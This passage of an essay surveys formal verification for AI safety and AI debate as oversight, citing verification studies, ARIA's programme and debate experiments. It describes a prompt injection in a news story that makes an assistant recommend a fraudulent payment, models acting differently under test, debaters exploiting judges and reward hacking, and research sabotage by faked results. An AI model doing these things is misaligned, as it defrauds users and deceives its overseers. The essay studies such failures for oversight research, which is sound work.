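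Both projects have held up well. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research thesis from May 2026, Ammann cites a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. In one exercise, hackers who already controlled part of the helicopter's computer had six weeks to break into the rest, and failed.

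### Where testers found the bugs

Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with a tool that generates random C programs. Each program does some calculations and prints a number. The tool avoids anything the rules of C leave open, so if the same program prints different numbers when compiled with two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

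CompCert was one of the 11. The first mistranslations the team found in it came from the front end, which reads the source text and which Leroy had not verified. Other errors came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. A certain PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can be anything from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert tried to give it −44,432. The description had left out the limit. Leroy's proof was valid, but it was about a slightly different processor from the one people could buy. (The next tool in the chain noticed the impossible number and rejected it.)

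By early 2011 the development version of CompCert no longer had these faults. Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time without finding another mistranslation. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in the stages that rearrange and optimise a program, which Leroy had proved correct in CompCert.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied three verified distributed systems, which keep data on several computers so that it survives when one of them fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they read the code and tested the parts that the proofs relied on. They found 16 bugs:

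| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk or client programs | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. One proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could corrupt the data. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. One tool could report that a program was correct when the prover had crashed.

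So a proof is about a mathematical model, and the real system behaves like the model only while the assumptions hold. Proofs are still useful despite this serious limitation. Testers could hardly find a bug in the parts that developers had proved correct, and learned to look at the boundaries of the proofs instead. Better theory could also have caught some of the mistakes. CompCert's developers later extended their proof to more of the front end, and the seL4 team found a way to check the machine code against the C. Each extension covers more of the system, but the proof eventually depends on assumptions about hardware, which attacks such as Rowhammer can break, or about people.

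A specification can't be extended in the same way, because there is nothing formal to check it against. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input, and no proof about the program would reveal this, because the omission is in the specification.

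### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend such proofs to AI systems that act on the physical world. The approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect things outside it. A *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people can check this evidence.

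Suppose a town lets an AI control the pump that fills its water tank. The AI tries to pump when electricity is cheap, and nobody understands how it decides. Every hour it chooses an amount of water *u* to pump, between 0 and 50 cubic metres.

The world model is that a tank holding *x* cubic metres will hold *x* + *u* − *d* an hour later, where *d* is the amount people use. According to the town's records, *d* is always between 10 and 40. The specification is that the tank must always hold between 50 and 150 cubic metres, because the taps run dry below that range and the tank overflows above it.

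The verifier has to make sure that the level stays in range whatever people use. If they use 40, the tank will hold *x* + *u* − 40, which must be at least 50. If they use 10, it will hold *x* + *u* − 10, which must be at most 150. So the AI's choice is safe when

90 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 160 − *x*

When the tank holds 60, for example, the AI must pump at least 30. A simple program can check this every hour and replace any unsafe choice with the nearest safe one. There is always a safe choice. At the lowest permitted level of 50, the AI can pump anything from 40 to 50, and at the highest level of 150, anything from 0 to 10. So if the tank starts in range, it stays in range for ever, even if the AI is far cleverer than the people who wrote the check.

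The approach is attractive because the town only has to examine what the AI proposes to do, not its inner workings. The goal of Ammann's programme is to find the equivalent of the 50-to-150 range for systems far too complicated to work out by hand, such as power grids. An AI would do the hard work of finding such a certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it.

The guarantee fails if firefighters connect their hoses and use 60 cubic metres in an hour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow for this, because their specifications can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. But someone still has to estimate that probability. A year has 8,760 hours, so if demand goes above 40 cubic metres in one hour out of a million, the chance of it happening in a given year is below 1%. To be 95% confident from records alone that the rate is that low, the town would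 need about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without such an event. It would do better to ask the fire brigade how much water its hoses use and build a bigger tank.

The specification is also incomplete. It covers the amount of water in the tank but not the water's quality, so if the AI could also choose the source, it could fill the tank from the river and still meet the specification.

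### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to carry out this plan is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested that scientific world models combined with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe to use. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), followed a few months later and promised to work on "constructing guaranteed safety".

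ARIA originally divided the work into three areas. The first was to develop a language for world models and specifications, along with software for checking proofs. The second was to use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train systems that could be verified. The third was to apply the results to real problems, such as running energy networks or planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped that demonstrations in the third area would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified system that checks the AI's proposed actions, much as the town's program checks the pump.

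ARIA has since changed the plan. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning work, and had offered to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals, but then cancelled that part of the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI systems were improving so fast that it made more sense to build better tools for them than to train specialised systems. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced Ammann as the new director.

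In her thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into tools, partly because she thinks an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, at least in time to matter. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. In August 2026 ARIA moved the wider research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. In a note added to Dalrymple's original document, ARIA says that the area's remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding.

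The original plan might also have failed for technical reasons, because nobody had shown that a gatekeeper could control a very capable AI. But ARIA gave it up before finding out, partly because it no longer expected governments and companies to agree to use a gatekeeper, a problem that mathematicians working on the tools could not have fixed.

The current plan is closer to what has already worked. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call asks for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be too laborious. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they verify, which seems wise given what Yang and Fonseca found.

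### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, whose doubts about formal verification started the discussion of physics described earlier, thinks proponents of plans like these promise far too much. He admires formal verification where it works. Engineers used it to show that certain bugs wouldn't make the Perseverance lander's software fail, and the lander reached Mars safely in 2021. But the proof covered only the software. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

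He expects the same of AI, because mathematicians prove things about symbols and not about the world. His main example is self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them, and lives depend on them, but no company sells one with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers can prove some useful things about cars, such as how large a gap one needs to leave behind another. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car behind takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the one in front can brake at up to 8. The car behind needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop and the one in front needs at least 56, so a gap of 34 metres is enough to prevent a collision. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking to 4, the gap has to be 71 metres. The calculation also doesn't help if the car fails to detect what is ahead. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his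 Tesla, on Autopilot, didn't detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky.

Omohundro agrees that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He wants engineers to put a reliable limit on the probability of failure, limit the damage, and prevent attackers from causing failures. He cites bridges as an example of what good engineering models can achieve.

Another participant objected that the rules for designing bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stay up. Someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and look for a case the rules didn't cover. Omohundro conceded that current rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He would write stricter ones and search systematically through everything an attacker could do.

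They also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A participant pointed out that designing a safe ship is only the first step. Managers have to approve the design without removing safety features, shipbuilders have to follow it, and the crew has to maintain the ship properly for decades. A proof helps mainly with the design. Omohundro agreed that this was true today, but expected robots to do much of the physical work in future, with formal rules governing every stage from raw materials to maintenance. This would require major changes to the shipping industry, and someone would have to persuade shipowners to pay for them.

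Dickson also objects that the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous organisms. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Collecting the data to start such a simulation would be just as difficult. Google's researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

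Omohundro had something simpler in mind, a machine that would make only sequences digitally signed by an approved organization and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This is a much better idea than simulating a human body, and parts of it might be provable with current methods. But the proof would be that the machine makes only sequences the organization has signed. The organization's scientists and officials would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, and they would sometimes be wrong.

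A software developer raised a harder case, in which a program sends a series of normal requests to someone else's database and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. To prove in advance that the program would never do this, its author would have to account for every way in which anything on the internet might go wrong. Omohundro would instead prove that the database can withstand any request. This is clearly the right approach for a single database, but protecting society as a whole this way would mean rebuilding nearly everything that an AI could attack. Even that might not be enough, because a hostile AI could secretly set up its own equipment. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said that his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

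Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the actual machine they are using. A buyer can check every line of a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but the machine they receive might have a faulty chip or a secret back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet can check even less. He concludes that proofs would have to come with continual physical inspections, which AI companies may not accept. Omohundro hopes that tamper-proof hardware and trustworthy records of how each part was made can provide most of this assurance. Ammann treats the question as an open problem, and points out that a proof achieves little unless regulators and other organisations will rely on it.

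One reader thought Dickson had been unfair, because Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow for probabilities and for weaker kinds of evidence than a formal proof. Dickson replied that weaker guarantees don't achieve what people are excited about, since a 1% chance that a machine will make a dangerous virus is unacceptable when someone is trying to make it do so. He is right about that case, but a limit on the probability would be very useful in many others, such as the town's water tank.

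Dickson and Omohundro disagree less than they appear to. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making software and cars safer, and Omohundro admits that engineers will probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. They disagree most about whether that can ever be enough against an AI that looks for the gaps.

### Proofs about neural networks

The town didn't have to prove anything about the AI itself because it could check every choice the AI made. Checking each choice doesn't work when the harm is hard to recognise in a single action, as with a chatbot that gradually misleads someone. In such cases, researchers would like to prove something about the neural network itself.

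Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was working on a doctorate in software testing and verification before he joined Anthropic, thought there were so many fatal objections to this that he didn't know where to begin. He offered $1,000 to anyone who, by 2023, could solve a problem he considered far easier. For a network that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy, they had to find, with proof, the most that changing one pixel of an image by the smallest possible amount can change the probability the network gives to some digit.

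The problem avoids all of Dickson's complaints, since it involves no physics, people or missing data and can be specified in one sentence. But there are 256<sup>784</sup> possible images of the usual size, a number with almost 1,900 digits, so nobody can try them all. Tracking ranges of values through the network tends to give bounds too loose to be interesting. Omohundro's alternative, a simpler program with a proof, works only if such a program exists, and nobody has written a simple program that can do everything a large language model can.

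### Safe, trusted and general

Some researchers argue that the difficulty goes deeper. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
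- A system is an *artificial general intelligence* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The simplest version of the proof uses a program that sends the AI a question about whether that same program will eventually stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. If the AI gives any other answer, or none, the program stops at once.

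A safe AI can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false. So the program stops. People who trust the AI can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but the AI can't give that answer. Because people can solve a problem that the AI can't, the AI isn't a general intelligence by the third definition. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through a network, and they also cover systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

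Panigrahy and Sharan's proof is correct, but it shows much less about AI safety than the paper's title suggests. One contrived question is enough to disqualify a system that is better than people at everything else. A second AI that trusted the first could answer that question easily, but there would be a similar question it couldn't answer. People have the same limitation. Rina, for example, can't truthfully say yes to the sentence "Rina will never truthfully say yes to this sentence", even though the sentence is true. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out systems that are safe, trusted and general in a more practical sense.

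Omohundro answers results of this kind much as Großmann does, by pointing out that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify. But he goes too far in saying that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property a system has. The theorem guarantees a proof only of what follows from the axioms. Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem shows that some true statements don't follow from them, and the statement that a program will never do something can be among them. In practice this matters less than the difficulty of finding proofs and the risk of proving the wrong thing.

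### Specifications as a missing layer

Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that specification is the weakest part of AI oversight. They divide the technical side of oversight into five parts: making an AI's actions visible, specifying what it may do, enforcing the rules, evaluating the results, and calling in a human when something goes wrong. The other four depend on specification. A monitor can't flag bad behaviour, for example, until someone has defined it.

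They illustrate this with an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes an accurate news story with a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend that the client send money to a certain account. The assistant obeys, and a busy manager who has trusted it for four months sends the email with a few small changes. The client loses the money.

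The firm had logs of everything the assistant did, and the assistant could only draft emails. But Kumar and Jha say the firm lacked a rule, written in a form that a computer could check, that material from the news service may inform a summary but may not lead to a recommendation that the client act.

They say specification hasn't become a proper engineering discipline. People who write specifications for AI have no common vocabulary, no agreed principles of good design, no standard way to combine one team's rules with another's, and no settled practice for approving and changing them. Database designers have had agreed design principles since the 1970s. Each existing method solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's "constitutional" training uses principles in plain English, which almost anyone can write, but the rules are hard to separate from the trained network and update. Formal languages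 are precise, but a doctor or banker can't write in them without help.

Kumar and Jha see this mainly as a failure of coordination, since most of the pieces already exist in different fields. That is partly true, and it would help if companies shared their rules and their mistakes. But Kumar and Jha's own example shows that coordination isn't enough. A computer can easily check which account a payment goes to, but it is much harder to check whether a sentence recommends something. "Many investors are moving their money this week" might be a fact, a hint or both, and a program that judges such sentences will sometimes be wrong. They also describe the tendency of some models to behave differently during tests as a missing specification. Developers could easily write a rule that models must behave consistently, but they don't yet know how to train a model that reliably does so, or how to check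 that it does.

### AI-written proofs

The strongest argument for optimism is that AI can now do much of the work. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. At the time, the best systems could solve some of the problems in mathematics competitions for teenagers. The forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI systems were proving new results in research mathematics and writing some of the proofs in Lean, so that a computer could check them. This success doesn't refute Dickson, who had granted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about modelling and specification.

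Proofs suit AI unusually well because they are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, or even the country it runs in, if the checking program works. But that program needs to be very reliable, because an AI rewarded for "verified" results might discover a flaw like the one Fonseca and colleagues found, where a checker reported success when its prover crashed.

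The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write and another 11 to verify, not counting work on the tools. If the proofs had taken no effort, the total would have been a sixth of that. Such a reduction makes ARIA's plan to start with security software look sensible. It would also weaken one of Dickson's arguments, that we would already have more such proofs if they were practical, because until recently they took too much work.

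Someone would still have to read the specification. For seL4, it is more than half as long as the C code and written in a language few programmers know, and the proof would not catch a mistake in it. Ammann expects people to rely more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools to help people examine them.

AI can help here as well. Given the faulty rule for sorting a list, an AI could look for a useless program that obeys it and show the programmer that the program always returns an empty list. Most people would see the problem immediately. This works less well when people don't know or can't agree on what they want. The town might have to choose between keeping enough water for a major fire and keeping water bills low. An AI can calculate the tradeoffs, but the residents have to decide. Ammann's programme has a separate research area that funds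 social scientists to study how the people affected by a specification might have a say in it.

People may not adopt a program even when it comes with a proof. CompCert has been available since 2008, and makers of some aircraft and nuclear equipment have taken an interest in it, but most programmers still use GCC and its rival LLVM, which are free and produce faster code. Omohundro himself doubts that anyone will replace insecure power grid controllers or phone systems until a disaster forces them to.

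He gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that crashed millions of Windows computers with a faulty update in July 2024. Part of its software expected 21 values and received 20, so it read past the end of a list. A proof of the kind that exists for seL4 would have ruled this out. But the company already knew how to run a simple test that would have caught the error, and how to limit the damage by sending the update to a few customers first. A cheaper proof would have helped only if the company had decided to require one.

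In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues against the hope that developers can build an AI as good as the best scientists and then leave safety to it. He expects safety to require steady work as AI becomes more capable, rather than one brilliant idea. An AI scientist might well invent a better way to verify neural networks, which would be very valuable, but it would be less useful for persuading companies to release updates to a few customers first.

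Specifications may become the bottleneck. If AI systems write thousands of them a day, each with a valid proof attached, people won't have the time to read them all or the expertise to understand many of them. They will need a way to judge work they can't check line by line.

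## Debate between AI systems: from theorem to human judges

One way to judge work that nobody can check line by line is to have a second AI system attack it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to do this. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements to a human judge, who knows less than they do. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If lying loses, the systems should learn to tell the truth, even about things the judge couldn't have worked out alone. After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate.

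### Counting primes

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, but Bob knows there are 25. The judge doesn't know the answer, and is only willing to do a few sums and test whether one number is prime.

Alice has to split her range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split that one. If she always puts the extra prime in the upper half, Bob follows it to 51–100, then 76–100, 89–100, 95–100, 98–100 and 99–100. After seven splits Alice has to claim that 100 is prime. The judge sees that 100 is 10 × 10, and Alice loses.

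For numbers up to a trillion, the same debate takes about 40 splits. The judge still does one sum per split and tests one number. Irving and colleagues, who give a version of this example, note that Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start, because Bob then has no wrong half to point to.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem generalises this example. A method takes *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer some questions alone. If one AI system offers evidence for its answer, the judge can also settle questions whose evidence is easy to check, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution. These questions make up the class NP.

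With two systems debating, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. It includes whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. The answer is yes if

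∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

which means that Alice has a move *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until the judge *H* looks at the final position of game *q* and declares her the winner. There are far too many possible games to examine. But if both players are perfect, one game is enough to show who wins, and even a beginner can count the score.

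The judge may not have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places in the transcript that a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Making a problem a thousand times larger therefore adds about ten places, up to a constant factor.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is always right about the final step. To apply the idea to real debates, Irving and colleagues also had to assume their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this is true in any particular setting.

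"AI safety via debate" first tested the idea with a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. This was encouraging, but the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and the judge wasn't a person who might already have an opinion about the answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

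The first problems were with the assumption of perfect play. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Under the new rules for AI systems, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that had no information about which part of the argument the debate had moved on to.

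They had no remedy for what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a mistake that neither debater can find. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. Bob could beat Alice in the earlier example only because he could count the primes in each half.

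Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the judge might learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could construct an argument that looked just like an honest one.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will find it correct 999 times out of 1,000, almost as often as in an honest argument, where every step is correct. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 950 steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

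Honest arguments were also hard to judge. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the two sides disagreed very little about any final step. One might call it certain and the other 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable requirement.

Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, noting that perfect play might take too much computing power. The experiments showed that people could often create the problem on purpose, in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes had been "overly optimistic", because those hopes relied on a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power.

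### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists first fixed this by requiring debaters to write out their arguments in full, with enough detail to answer any plausible objection. This works, but it gives up debate's main advantage, which is that nobody has to go through the whole argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the mistake to estimating how likely claims are to be true. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down in the same way, and they continue until they reach one the human judge can decide. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she predicted and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.

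Suppose that one of Alice's ten claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and bets that his estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that his estimate is too high also gains her nothing on average, so she can't profit from the false claim without knowing which one it is.

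Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this game that together imply Alice does best by answering correctly. First, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward, whatever Bob does, if she knows the answers to all her own claims and her argument is *stable*. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to roughly that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

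An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. Here *ρ* is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the studies tend to fail together. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain exactly one mistake.

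If Alice's argument isn't stable, Bob can win by doubting it, even when it is correct. Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, but the new rules reject both if they are unstable. Rejecting both is safe, but it makes debate less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

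The proof also allows Bob computing power that includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims Alice makes at each stage. With three claims that factor is 512, and with ten it is about a billion. Bob might manage with much less, but arguments become stable by drawing on many pieces of evidence, and the bound grows fastest in those cases. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. It therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

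People who want theory first can still take encouragement from this history. Theorists anticipated the failure, experimenters showed it was common, and theorists designed new rules to address it. It's hard to see how anyone would have found the new scoring system just by holding more debates under the old rules.

But this fixes only the assumption about the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still model the human judge as an *oracle*, something that always gives the right answer when asked.

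### Questions about judges

Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell had turned to the human judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which describes debate as an amplifier. A strong judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, and so reach better answers. But a judge with a strong prejudice might reward whichever debater flattered it, and training would then produce systems that are very good at flattering prejudices. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it, but they didn't know which side of that level people are on.

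They list questions that they think only experiments can answer. How well do people judge debates without training, and does training help? Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in another? Are some kinds of questions or styles of debate easier to judge?

A group of judges can be more or less accurate than its individual members. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. The calculation doesn't show whether people judging debates are right more often than wrong, or whether their mistakes are independent.

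Language models in 2019 couldn't debate well enough for such tests, so Irving and Askell suggested using people as debaters too. In one informal trial, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, who wasn't an expert, picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, the organisers let judges ask questions, and every judge picked the honest expert. A mathematician studying the game would have little reason to think of this problem, because the judge in the mathematical version always understands the question.

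### Experiments with human and model judges

Language models can now debate, and experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Some also compare debate with letting the judge answer without help.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the earlier results, which depended on what the judge could see. When Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This difference matters because an AI system cleverer than its judge won't always have a text to quote from.

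People may also have made up their minds already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. This suggested that models might replace human judges.

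Carro and colleagues have since found the opposite pattern. They chose 10 scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote 10 pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 human participants and also tested several language models as judges.

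| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for human consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. Debate clearly helped people. However, they were choosing between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and with only about a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

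Voting helped people more than discussion did. When groups of human judges talked after the debate, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. For language models, neither voting nor larger groups made a significant difference. Most of these groups were copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes, like the separately written programs that Leveson discussed.

The groups of models also provide some evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers instructed some of the models to start with a false belief about the subject. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so the truth had an advantage only in the mixed groups.

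These experiments tested debate without training the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite two recent attempts to train them. In one, training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, systems trained through debate cheated for reward less often than systems trained with a standard method. The gap in ability between debaters and judges may matter more in future. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games for testing oversight. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

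Random mistakes by judges would do limited harm in training. If the judge picked the liar in 10% of debates at random, honesty would still win 90% of the time, and the systems would learn to be honest. But if the judge always disbelieved bad news, and bad news came up in 10% of debates, the systems would learn to lie whenever the truth was bad news. Theorists can study the effects of such a bias. In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues showed that it could let dishonest debaters win and suggested that a diverse jury might help. But theorists can't work out from the rules of debate which biases people have. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people overseeing an AI system that was usually but not always right, and shows that even giving such judges useful help isn't simple.

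### A safety case for debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has tried to set out everything that would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. They consider the danger that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

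They describe what the company would have to show and how it might do so:

| What the company must show | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Systems with realistic computing power can play the honest strategy | A proof |
| Debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every possible argument | A proof |
| Small errors along the way don't change that answer | None yet |
| Training finds the best strategy, and the system isn't deliberately avoiding some strategies | Early ideas, but no reliable method |
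| Human judges aren't wrong in systematic ways | Trial debates, including some on questions with known answers |
| The system stays honest in use | Continued training while it works |
| A few mistakes can't cause a disaster | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

Only the first two rows require a theorem about debate. Buhl and colleagues expect the row about human judges to be one of the hardest. In mathematics, for instance, they can compare judges' answers with the truth, but judges who do well there may do badly on questions nobody can check.

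The result of the calculation in the last row depends heavily on the other rows. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs at least five bad ones to sabotage a paper. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the system will succeed in about 0.4% of runs, but a 1% chance raises that to about 97%. A system that chose when to take bad actions could do more damage with the same number of them, so the company would also have to show that five well-chosen ones aren't enough.

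Buhl and colleagues say the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable, which they don't expect to be true of the most dangerous systems. They published the argument before the theorists corrected the main theorem, but it had gaps besides that theorem.

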